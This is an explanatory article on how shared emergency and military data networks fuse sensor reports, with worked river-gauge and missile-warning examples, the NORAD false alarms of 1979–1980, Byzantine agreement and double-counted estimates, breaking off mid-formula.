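# Shared data networks of agencies, militaries and AI systems in emergencies, and what corrupted inputs do to them

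## How reports from many agencies become one picture and one forecast

During a flood, wildfire, missile attack or war, each responding organisation holds part of the information. A river authority has gauges, a weather service has satellites and models, an air force has radars, and an intelligence agency has intercepts and informants. Shared data networks combine this information, usually into a common operational picture, which is a single display of the unfolding situation that several organisations share. It is typically a map with symbols for ships, aircraft, fires, floodwater or troops, and a duty officer in one city sees the same symbols as a pilot in another. Many of these networks also forecast events, such as how high a flood will crest or where a missile will land.

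The shared picture and forecast rely on data fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate. According to Koch's *Tracking and Sensor Data Fusion* (2014), the Joint Directors of Laboratories, an advisory board to the US Department of Defense, coined the term in 1984 and made a first attempt to organize the field. Fusion is useful because several sensors together support more specific conclusions than any one of them alone, as Hall and Llinas explain in *Multisensor Data Fusion*. For example, a radar measures a ship's distance but can't identify it by name. A radio beacon on the ship broadcasts a name, but that name is wrong if the crew entered it incorrectly.

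Engineers customarily split the work into four levels, a division that *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001), a standard course text, calls somewhat arbitrary but useful. Levels one and two use numerical data to estimate where an object is, how fast it moves and what type it is. Levels three and four add written reports and human judgment to assess what this means, such as whether the object is a threat and what to do about it. Software has since taken on some of this higher-level work. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on AI in command systems, describes machines that sort and correlate incoming data and sometimes propose explanations for it, while staff spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means.

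### The path of one report

Suppose a freighter loses power in a storm off a busy coast. In the sensing step, a coastal radar sends out a pulse and receives an echo from the ship. The echo arrives mixed with echoes from waves, rain and other hulls, which radar engineers call clutter, so a processor passes on only returns above a set strength as detections. Raising this threshold reduces false detections but causes the processor to miss more small boats. Each detection is a short record of the time, bearing and distance, and in a well-designed system it also includes an estimate of the error in each.

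The software now has to match the detection to a track, which is the system's running record of one object, with an identifier, position, course and identity. Durrant-Whyte distinguishes ordinary tracking, which handles uncertainty about where a measurement lies, from matching, which handles uncertainty about which object it came from. This distinction matters for most of the failures in this field. The simplest rule assigns each track the nearest detection, which is usually good enough in open water. In a crowded anchorage, two tracks may both lie close to one echo, and choosing the best match for each ship separately can produce the wrong set of matches overall. Some systems therefore average over every plausible match, weighted by its probability, though Durrant-Whyte passes on a remark that this method never gives its user a wholly wrong or wholly right answer. Others keep several rival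 versions of the track and drop the unlikely ones as evidence comes in.

Unlike a bad measurement, a bad match attaches accurate data to the wrong object. Adding sensors does not necessarily help. *Fusion of sensors with dissimilar measurement/tracking accuracies* finds that when one sensor can separate a cluster of targets and another cannot, the fused track is, under certain conditions, worse than the worst sensor's. The paper proposes changing the matching step to fix this.

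If the match is right, the system fuses the radar's position for the freighter with the beacon's and perhaps a patrol aircraft's, moving the track to a weighted average of them. One central computer can do this using every raw reading, or each site can build its own tracks and send only those. Durrant-Whyte notes that local processing reduces the traffic and the load on the centre. But the centre may then not have the raw readings to check when a track looks odd.

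The software uses the fused track to project the freighter's drift over the next minutes and hours. A coastguard officer uses this forecast to see when the ship will reach the rocks. The software also uses it to predict where the next echo should appear, so past estimates influence which new data the system accepts. The display then shows the result as a symbol on a map, which usually looks precise no matter how uncertain the position is. The officer uses that symbol to decide whether to send a tug.

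Pfaff opens with an invented scenario that follows the same chain at higher levels. Sensors pick up armoured vehicles in a contested valley, and a pattern-recognition model flags their spacing as too wide for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint or that it protects something valuable, such as air defences, and they direct the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either idea. The model revises its output as evidence arrives. To make such searches possible, the software keeps one "bucket" for each person, place or thing and puts every relevant item in it, whatever its source. Pfaff favours these systems overall but names three ways they can distort a staff's understanding: a brittle model, biased data, and a staff that treats a probability as a certainty. The buckets add a fourth hazard, because an item placed in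 the wrong one can seem more credible alongside the true items already there.

### Live sensors, satellite products and classified reports

Data enters this chain in three main forms, which go out of date at different rates. Live sensors such as radars, river gauges and seismometers send numerical readings every few seconds or minutes, and their manufacturers have measured how large the errors are. These sensors fail often, but a working network exposes many of the failures quickly.

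A satellite product takes more steps to produce. The satellite has to pass over the area or already be watching it, the data has to reach the ground, and software or an analyst has to turn the image into a flood map or a list of damaged bridges. A map that arrives at noon may therefore show the river as it was at nine. Some of these products come to civil forecasters from military satellites, so a decision inside a defence ministry can leave a hurricane forecast with less data. Satellite imagery also goes into databases that are updated less often. Pfaff calls the bottom layer of a command system foundational data, meaning geographical information, strategic intelligence, supply networks and policy documents. This layer changes more slowly than the tactical layers and everything above depends on it, which makes an old error there hard to notice from the operations floor.

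Classified reports take the longest route into the shared picture. For example, an intercepted call might reveal that the freighter is carrying explosives. The coastguard needs to know this but isn't cleared to see the intercept. US agencies handle this with a tearline, a portion of a report written for wider release. *ICD 209 Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires a tearline to give the substance of the report without identifying sources or methods, and to stay consistent with the original's facts and judgments.

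A tearline omits much of the provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what was done to it. A later directive, ODNI's *ICD 208 Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), asks for sourcing that lets readers find the underlying sources, but readers without the clearance cannot follow such references. *Show Your Work*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, lists what a commander needs to weigh an informant's report: how reliable the informant has been, how direct their access is, and how recent the information is. A careful tearline may still convey some of this in general words. But "one untested source believes" can easily reach the shared picture as a plain statement, and nobody downstream can restore the missing caveat.

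The cleaned text must still pass through a cross-domain guard to move from a secret network to a less secret one. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a guard as a computer system that acts as a gateway between two systems with different security policies and that both sides trust to mediate the transfer. IADC Lexicon's *Guard*, which reproduces an industrial security standard, says the device may serve to stop sensitive information from leaking out of the more secure network or to protect the integrity of the data inside that network.

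In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing, Adam (2024) explains how networks at different secrecy levels are connected. Each network runs at one secrecy level under one authority. An access device lets an analyst on a high network view a low one by sending keystrokes down and a video image up, so no files cross. A transfer device moves data in one or both directions and filters it to remove malicious content and reduce leaks. Some devices also change the data's secrecy label. Adam says an ordinary firewall joins networks at the same level, whereas a guard between different levels blocks traffic by default and allows only a few services, such as e-mail, messages and file transfer.

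Both stages add delay. Someone has to write the tearline, and the data then has to be transferred, manually or automatically. The delay is worse when no approved route exists. Adam estimates that a new device takes at least two to five years and millions of dollars to develop, and so recommends buying or adapting an existing one. An agency that discovers during a flood that it has no approved way to receive its partner's data may resort to carrying files by hand on removable media, a practice that Adam associates with leaks and malware infections. A guard's filters check whether data is safe to release and free of malicious code, but not whether it is accurate, so a false report that the river is at four metres will pass if it is in the right format.

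### Five kinds of corrupted input

"Corrupted" here describes any input that misleads the system about the real situation, not only damaged files. There are five kinds.

Wrong data is inaccurate from the start, while stale data was once correct and no longer is. Missing data can look the same as a report that nothing is wrong, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery is as silent as one that detects no smoke. Data can also be repeated as if it were new. Analysts call it circular reporting when one report returns by several routes and the recipient counts each arrival as independent confirmation. Every repeat makes the estimate look more certain than the evidence allows. Planted data comes from an adversary, who usually has some idea of the checks it has to pass.

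The kinds overlap. A river gauge jammed by driftwood keeps sending the last level it measured. Each message has a new time stamp, so a check on message age doesn't detect that the reading is stale.

### Fusing two river gauges

How much harm one such gauge can do depends on the weight it gets. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Biswas and colleagues, 2017) explains the usual rule for setting weights, which is also part of the Kalman filter, the tracking method Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. A source's standard deviation measures how widely its readings scatter. Its variance is the square of the standard deviation, and its precision is one divided by the variance. The rule weights each source in proportion to its precision, which gives the linear combination with the smallest variance when the sources' errors are uncorrelated. The precision of the result is then the sum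 of the individual precisions.

Take two gauges on one stretch of river. Gauge A reads 4.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and gauge B reads 4.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Their precisions are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.04 = 25. So

fused level = (100 × 4.0 + 25 × 4.2) / 125 = 4.04 m

standard deviation = √(1/125) ≈ 0.09 m

The fused figure is close to the reading from A, the better gauge, and slightly more precise than that reading alone because the poorer gauge adds some information. If the alarm is set at 3.5 m, this figure sets off the sirens.

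Now let A jam at 2.0 m while B still reads 4.2 m:

fused level = (100 × 2.0 + 25 × 4.2) / 125 = 2.44 m

The standard deviation is still 0.09 m, because its formula uses only the stated variances, not the readings. The system now reports, with the same small uncertainty, that the river is more than a metre below the alarm level. The sirens therefore don't sound, even though the water is at about four metres.

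Pei and colleagues' distinction between precision and accuracy explains this. Precision is how closely a source's readings cluster together, and accuracy is how close they are to the truth. The weights in the formula reflect only precision. A jammed gauge is, in a sense, perfectly precise, since it keeps repeating one number. A system that re-estimated each gauge's variance from its recent readings could therefore give the broken gauge even more weight.

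### What a gate can catch

The standard defence is a gate, a test that rejects any report too far from what the system expects. In Durrant-Whyte's version, the software subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one and divides the difference by the spread expected from the uncertainty in both. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, accepting everything within three standard deviations keeps about 99.7 per cent of uncorrupted readings. For positions on a map, the gate is an ellipse around the expected point.

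Durrant-Whyte gives a similar test for whether two tracks describe the same object, and it also works for the gauges. The difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22 m. When both gauges work, their 0.2 m difference is 0.9 standard deviations, which is normal. When A is jammed, the difference is 2.2 m, or 9.8 standard deviations. Chance does not produce a difference that large, so at least one gauge is wrong.

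The test cannot show which instrument is wrong, because the arithmetic is the same whether A is stuck low or B is reading far too high. A rule that keeps the more precise instrument when two disagree would keep A, which is the broken one.

Comparing each gauge with the forecast catches a sudden failure in A, since rivers rarely fall two metres in a few minutes. But it can reject the working gauge, B, if A jammed at 2.0 m before the rain began. When B reads 2.5 m, the gauges are 2.2 standard deviations apart, within a gate of three, so both are accepted and the fused level is 2.1 m. If the software expects little change and B next reads 3.0 m, B is 4.1 standard deviations from the prediction, so the gate rejects B and accepts A. A narrow gate may also reject the only correct reading showing that a dam has failed, but widening it to allow for fast-rising water admits more faults.

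Smaller errors get through without any of this. Suppose the river is at 3.6 m and B reads correctly, but silt has shifted A, which reads 3.3 m. The gauges differ by 1.3 standard deviations, so the gate accepts both. The fused level is 3.36 m, and the 3.5 m alarm does not sound. Comparing the gauges also can't reveal an error they share, for example because surveyors set both from the same faulty benchmark. To settle any of these cases, the operators need another source of information, such as a third gauge with a separate benchmark or a person on the bank with a measuring staff.

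## Missile warning, from 1958: false attacks and the demand for a second sensor

Air-defence engineers faced the problem of the two river gauges on a continental scale. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted a single picture of all aircraft approaching North America, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a computer network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). The first site opened in 1958. Radar stations sent their detections over telephone lines to the nearest direction centre, where, according to MITRE, a US research company, a large computer processed them. The magazine Popular Electronics (1956) also listed as inputs weather data, reports from volunteer sky-watchers in the Ground Observer Corps, and flight plans, which helped to identify friendly aircraft.

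SAGE linked 23 sites, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, and each site had two computers so that one could take over if the other failed. The second computer did not protect against bad data, since a false radar report would affect both equally. By 1963, when the whole network was working, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

Missiles left much less time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning and the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. An early radar system gave three to seven minutes of warning for missiles launched from submarines near the coast. False alarms began almost at once. On 5 October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up the moon rising over Norway and reported dozens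 of incoming Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

### How a warning reached four command posts

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the network as it stood two decades later. Four command posts shared its data. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska had to get its bombers off the ground before missiles could destroy them. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland.

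The basic design rule was to detect missiles by two different physical methods. Satellites sensed the heat of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later ground radars bounced radio waves off the missile. A hot patch on the ground can fool a heat sensor but returns no radar echo from space, while space junk that can fool a radar doesn't burn like a rocket motor at launch.

The satellites and the newer Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data straight to all four posts. Other sensors, including the older Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars, sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the result. A SAC officer could therefore compare two versions of the data on a submarine attack, but had only NORAD's version of the BMEWS data.

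NORAD also sent the other posts a constant stream of filler messages to prove that its lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

When something suspicious appeared, the duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. These conferences were frequent because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also respond to other sources of heat. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might have been threats to North America. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

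An alarm on 3 October 1979 tested the middle stage. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. He reported in a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that one of three west-coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine missile due to land off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a higher alert, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit. It was working and had detected a real object, so high confidence in the equipment was justified, but that did not establish what the object was.

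### November 1979: test data in the live system

Five weeks later the false data came from inside the network. In the early hours of 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Former CIA director Robert Gates retells Brzezinski's account of the night in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Odom called Brzezinski to say that about 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without Carter aboard.

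Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the checks in a report to Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the alarm. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 in flight. The conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from when the test data appeared until NORAD's formal assessment.

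GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the false warning to a test scenario that entered the live warning computers by mistake. Newspapers wrote that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive rejects that explanation and says NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, which passed into the live display for reasons nobody could establish. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not replicate the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

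Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating the connection and warning everyone concerned. But memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe how test data got into the live system twice more the following March. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. The staff recognised both errors at once. For the second test they had notified every user 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open. The precautions helped people recognise the false data, although they didn't keep it out. NORAD finally moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

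### June 1980: a chip that wrote the number 2

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC rang NORAD, where the screens showed nothing. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the count jumped to 200 and that, in less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

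Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, based on data that apparently came from the BMEWS radars. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it listed 220 land-based missiles, all as having already landed. The duty officer there called a display conference, then upgraded it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he meant the upgrade to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level triggered its own precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down a minute later.

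Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the operators had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The operators' check of the missile counts resembles the gate that tracking software applies to each new report.

The false numbers came from the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit was randomly replacing some of the zeros in the filler messages with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers, so NORAD could say with confidence that nothing was happening. For the same reason, NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

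To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again, after adding a program to catch any repeat. On 6 June the error came back and the program missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines a second time. NORAD immediately dismissed the display. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, though GAO's report lists it as one. Engineers who analysed the failures blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again under test.

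NORAD and SAC made several changes after this:

- The filler message now reports only the state of the line, in a format that nobody could confuse with an attack warning.
- New software compares each outgoing message with the data that went into it. A checking code also lets the receiving computer detect digits that changed on the way.
- NORAD has a screen showing what it is sending, and its commander must release every outgoing warning.
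- SAC's duty officer, who used to send crews to their aircraft on any sign of attack, must under most conditions first compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors.

The message checks would have caught the faulty chip but not the November test data, because that night the network accurately transmitted what was in the computer. Only comparison with the sensors guards against both. Even so, GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false events "have not stopped". It also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, and warned that their assessments of a real attack could therefore disagree.

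### What a second alarm is worth

The case for a second sensor rests on how rare attacks are. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a real attack at a given moment is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. Only about one in a thousand of its alarms would be real, so the sensor is not enough by itself.

Imagine a billion such moments. About 1,000 of them contain an attack, and the sensor gives an alarm in 990 of those. It also gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the rest, which is about 1,000,000. So

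probability of attack after one alarm = 990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

Now add a second sensor, equally good, that uses a different physical method and fails independently of the first. It confirms 99 per cent of the 990 true alarms, or about 980. It also gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the 1,000,000 false cases, or 1,000. So

probability of attack after two alarms = 980 / (980 + 1,000) ≈ 50%

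The second alarm raises the probability about 500 times, and it is still only even odds.

This calculation depends on the two sensors producing false alarms independently. If the second alarm is another screen fed by the same faulty processor, it will light up whenever the first one does, whether or not there is an attack, and the probability of an attack stays at 0.1 per cent. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault corrupts several seemingly independent sources at once. Partial dependence also makes the second alarm weaker evidence. If a false alarm on the first sensor comes with one on the second 1 per cent of the time, instead of 0.1 per cent, two alarms give a probability of attack of about 9 per cent.

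In June 1980 the screens at SAC and the Pentagon depended on the same equipment, which had a faulty chip. Luckily, the chip put different numbers on different screens, which revealed the fault. If every screen had shown "200", the matching numbers would have looked much more like confirmation.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which that chance is one in a thousand.

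| What the officer sees | Prior chance 1 in 1,000,000 | Prior chance 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two screens fed by one processor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| One alarm, second sensor working but silent | 0.001% | 1% |

In 1979 and 1980, the officers were in roughly the situation shown in the last row. A sensor that detects nothing is strong evidence against an attack if it is working and the missiles would already be within its view.

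Requiring two sensors to agree raises the share of attacks missed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and waiting for the second sensor takes time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and radars detect it several minutes after satellites do. A missile launched from a submarine may arrive much sooner. Hart and Goldwater therefore defended SAC's decision to have crews start their engines on unconfirmed data, since the crews could shut them down again.

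A second sensor also cannot help when the rocket is real and only its purpose is in doubt. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In January 1995 a large weather rocket off Norway looked on Russian radar like the start of a US attack. President Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). In both cases an infrared satellite would have confirmed the radar detection.

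### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the RYAN programme

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Much of what outsiders know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He did not believe the United States would start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed no missiles, though at first that meant little, because missiles so far away would still have been below the radars' horizon.

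Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered all five false alarms in the satellite's infrared sensor. Because the alarms shared a sensor and a cause, the last four added little evidence of an attack to the first. Five independent alarms would have made an attack nearly certain.

RYAN produced a similar false agreement among human observers. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began the programme in 1981 to look for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Headquarters in Moscow sent officers stationed abroad lists of signs to watch for, such as lights burning late in government ministries or unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues doubted the theory but reported the signs anyway because headquarters had asked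 for them.

These reports had a very high false-alarm rate. Ministries work late for many reasons, so a lit window is almost as likely in peacetime as before an attack, and a hundred such reports are hardly better evidence than one. The reports also shared a source, Moscow's own list, which makes RYAN very similar to circular reporting.

How much this frightened the Soviet leadership is still disputed. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A US intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, but some historians read documents released since then as evidence that they did. The National Security Archive (2014), which has published many of those documents, acknowledges that some people doubt there was a real war scare.

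### Built-in accidents or working safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the electronic error and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown had said much the same about November. Much in the record supports them. In every US case here, officers found within minutes that the screens did not match the sensors.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the parts of some systems interact in so many ways that nobody can foresee every combination of faults, and that the effects spread too fast for people to step in. In his view, accidents are normal in such systems. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact in new ways. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National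 Security Archive's summary of his work, officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual and so avoided asking what was wrong with the design and the organisation.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Perrow's theory well. The November 1979 alarm came from a test. Messages sent to check that the lines worked caused the first alarm in June 1980, and the attempt to find its cause set off the second.

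Sagan also argues that the same errors could have had worse consequences at another time, such as during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly argues that low tension in November 1979 helped the operators doubt what they saw. The table above suggests how much tension could matter, since a single alarm that means almost nothing in calm times gives even odds of a real attack in a crisis. But if a second, working sensor stays silent, the probability in a crisis falls to about 1 per cent, so the crisis argument is strongest where the second sensor is missing or has not yet had time to detect anything.

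False alarms can also weaken the response to a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers busy hunting for stray data could have handled a real attack at the same time, but they had no answer.

The incidents are good evidence for having independent sensors and giving officers time to consult them, but not for Brown's assurance that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action. A handful of errors caught in peacetime can't show that an error during a crisis would also be caught. The time available depends on policy as well as missile flight time. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that US plans to launch while under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. According to Global Issues, the US and Russian presidents could still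 choose in 2019 to retaliate before confirming an attack.

### AI and human control of nuclear warning

The Soviet Union dealt with the shortage of time partly by automating. According to the National Security Archive, its Perimeter system was meant to survive a strike that killed the leadership. If the system lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

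The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers warning as well as launch. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. Neither text forbids using AI to sort sensor data or draft the assessment that a person then approves.

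More recent US policy on military AI in general emphasizes speed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. A board can waive testing requirements that are not set in law. They write that a presidential memorandum in June called for reliable, controllable AI but named no office to ensure this and directed no money to the work. They also warn that the fluency of these models' recommendations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect contrary evidence.

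In missile warning, a human reviewer is only as useful as the evidence they can see. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected false attack warnings because they could see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. If an AI model merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, and officers saw only that assessment, the model would become a new common point of failure. Officers would still have the authority to reject a warning, but they would have no separate sensor data to check it against.

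## What mathematics says about faulty and repeated reports, from 1982

Officers dismissed the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources. Computer scientists and engineers have since worked out what comparison can establish when some sources are faulty, dishonest or copies of one another. Four of their proofs matter most for shared emergency networks. Each proof holds wherever its assumptions hold, but real emergencies tend to break at least one assumption in each.

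### Reaching agreement when one member is faulty

In June 1980 a single faulty chip sent different missile counts to different command posts. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this type of fault, in which one broken part sends conflicting information to the others. The US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command partly funded the work. The three had already published the central proof in April 1980, before the chip failed. Lamport acknowledged in a later note that the main reason for the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name.

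The paper imagines generals camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general sends an order to the rest, and a good procedure has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal recipients follow the same order.
- If the sender is loyal, they follow the order that the sender actually gave.

Three generals can't meet both conditions if one of them is a traitor. The reason is easier to see if the generals are a river authority, the police and the fire service. The authority sends each service either "evacuate" or "wait", and the services then tell each other what they received.

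Suppose the fire service's computer is faulty. The authority sends "evacuate" to the fire service and the police, but the fire service tells the police that its order was "wait". The police now have an order to evacuate and a report that contradicts it. Since the authority is not faulty, the police have to evacuate.

If the authority is faulty, it might send "evacuate" to the police and "wait" to the fire service. The fire service truthfully reports its order to the police, who now have the same two messages as before, so any rule that made them evacuate before will do so again. By the same reasoning, the fire service must obey its direct order and wait. The two sound services do opposite things, and no rule can prevent this, because the police cannot tell the two situations apart.

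Adding a fourth member, such as an ambulance service, solves the problem. Each of the three services passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If the fire service is faulty, the police hold "evacuate" from both the authority and the ambulance service and "wait" from the fire service, so they evacuate. If the authority is faulty, it can send different orders, but after the exchange all three services hold the same set of orders and so reach the same decision.

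A group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m faulty ones, which means four members for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. Lamport and colleagues extend the proof to larger groups by contradiction. If six members could cope with two faults, then three members could each act as two of the six and so cope with one fault, which is impossible. The same minimum applies when members need only agree roughly, such as generals who must attack within ten minutes of each other.

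The procedure also requires a lot of communication. With seven members and two possible faults, distributing one order takes three rounds and up to 120 messages.

Signatures remove the limit, so agreement is possible with any number of faulty members. A digital signature is extra data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. The faulty fire service can't invent a "wait" order, because it can't produce the authority's signature on one. If the authority signs two contradictory orders, the police and the fire service exchange them, and both can see that the authority is at fault. They then apply the same standing rule, such as "evacuate if in doubt". An old order still has a valid signature, so the paper recommends numbering the messages to guard against repeats.

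The assumption most likely to fail in a real emergency is that members can tell when a message is missing. To do so, they need a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. During a flood, a silent station may have lost power, or its message may be waiting in an overloaded telephone network or at a cross-domain guard. According to Lamport and colleagues, without synchronised clocks or something equivalent, the problem has no solution even if the faulty members do nothing worse than stay silent. Without signatures, a broken line also counts toward the number of faults the system can tolerate, just as a broken computer does.

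Even when the procedure works, it guarantees only that everyone uses the same input. In November 1979 the command posts could all have agreed on data that came from a test. The paper acknowledges this limit and says that a missile defence system should have several radars as well as several computers.

### One estimate counted as two

Using several radars improves an estimate only if the network knows which radar sent each report. The usual rule of adding up the reports' precisions assumes that their errors are uncorrelated, which may not be true of reports from the same radar.

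Imagine that the coastguard is tracking a drifting freighter. It knows the ship's position along the coast with a variance of 4 km², which is a standard deviation of 2 km. It sends the estimate to the navy, whose system gives the ship a new track number and sends the estimate back. The coastguard's software treats this as a second opinion:

1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P = 2

P is the variance the system reports for the combined estimate. The standard deviation on the screen falls to 1.4 km. But averaging a number with its own copy gives the same number, so the position and its real error have not changed, and the true variance is still 4. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same mistake with two estimates of variance 1, and calls the resulting variance of 0.5 unjustified because the copy added no independent information.

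Each further round trip halves the reported variance. After ten, the system reports a standard deviation of about 60 m, though no sensor has observed the ship since the start. A gate doesn't stop this, because a copied report matches the original exactly.

The gate may then reject good data. Suppose a patrol aircraft whose measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 km finds the freighter 2 km from the estimated position. With the true uncertainty, the gap is about one standard deviation and the gate accepts the sighting, but with the false figure of 60 m the gap is about four, so a gate set at three discards the only new information available.

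Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a remedy in 1997 called covariance intersection. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, credit the basic idea to earlier work under the name Gaussian intersection. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the formula is

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

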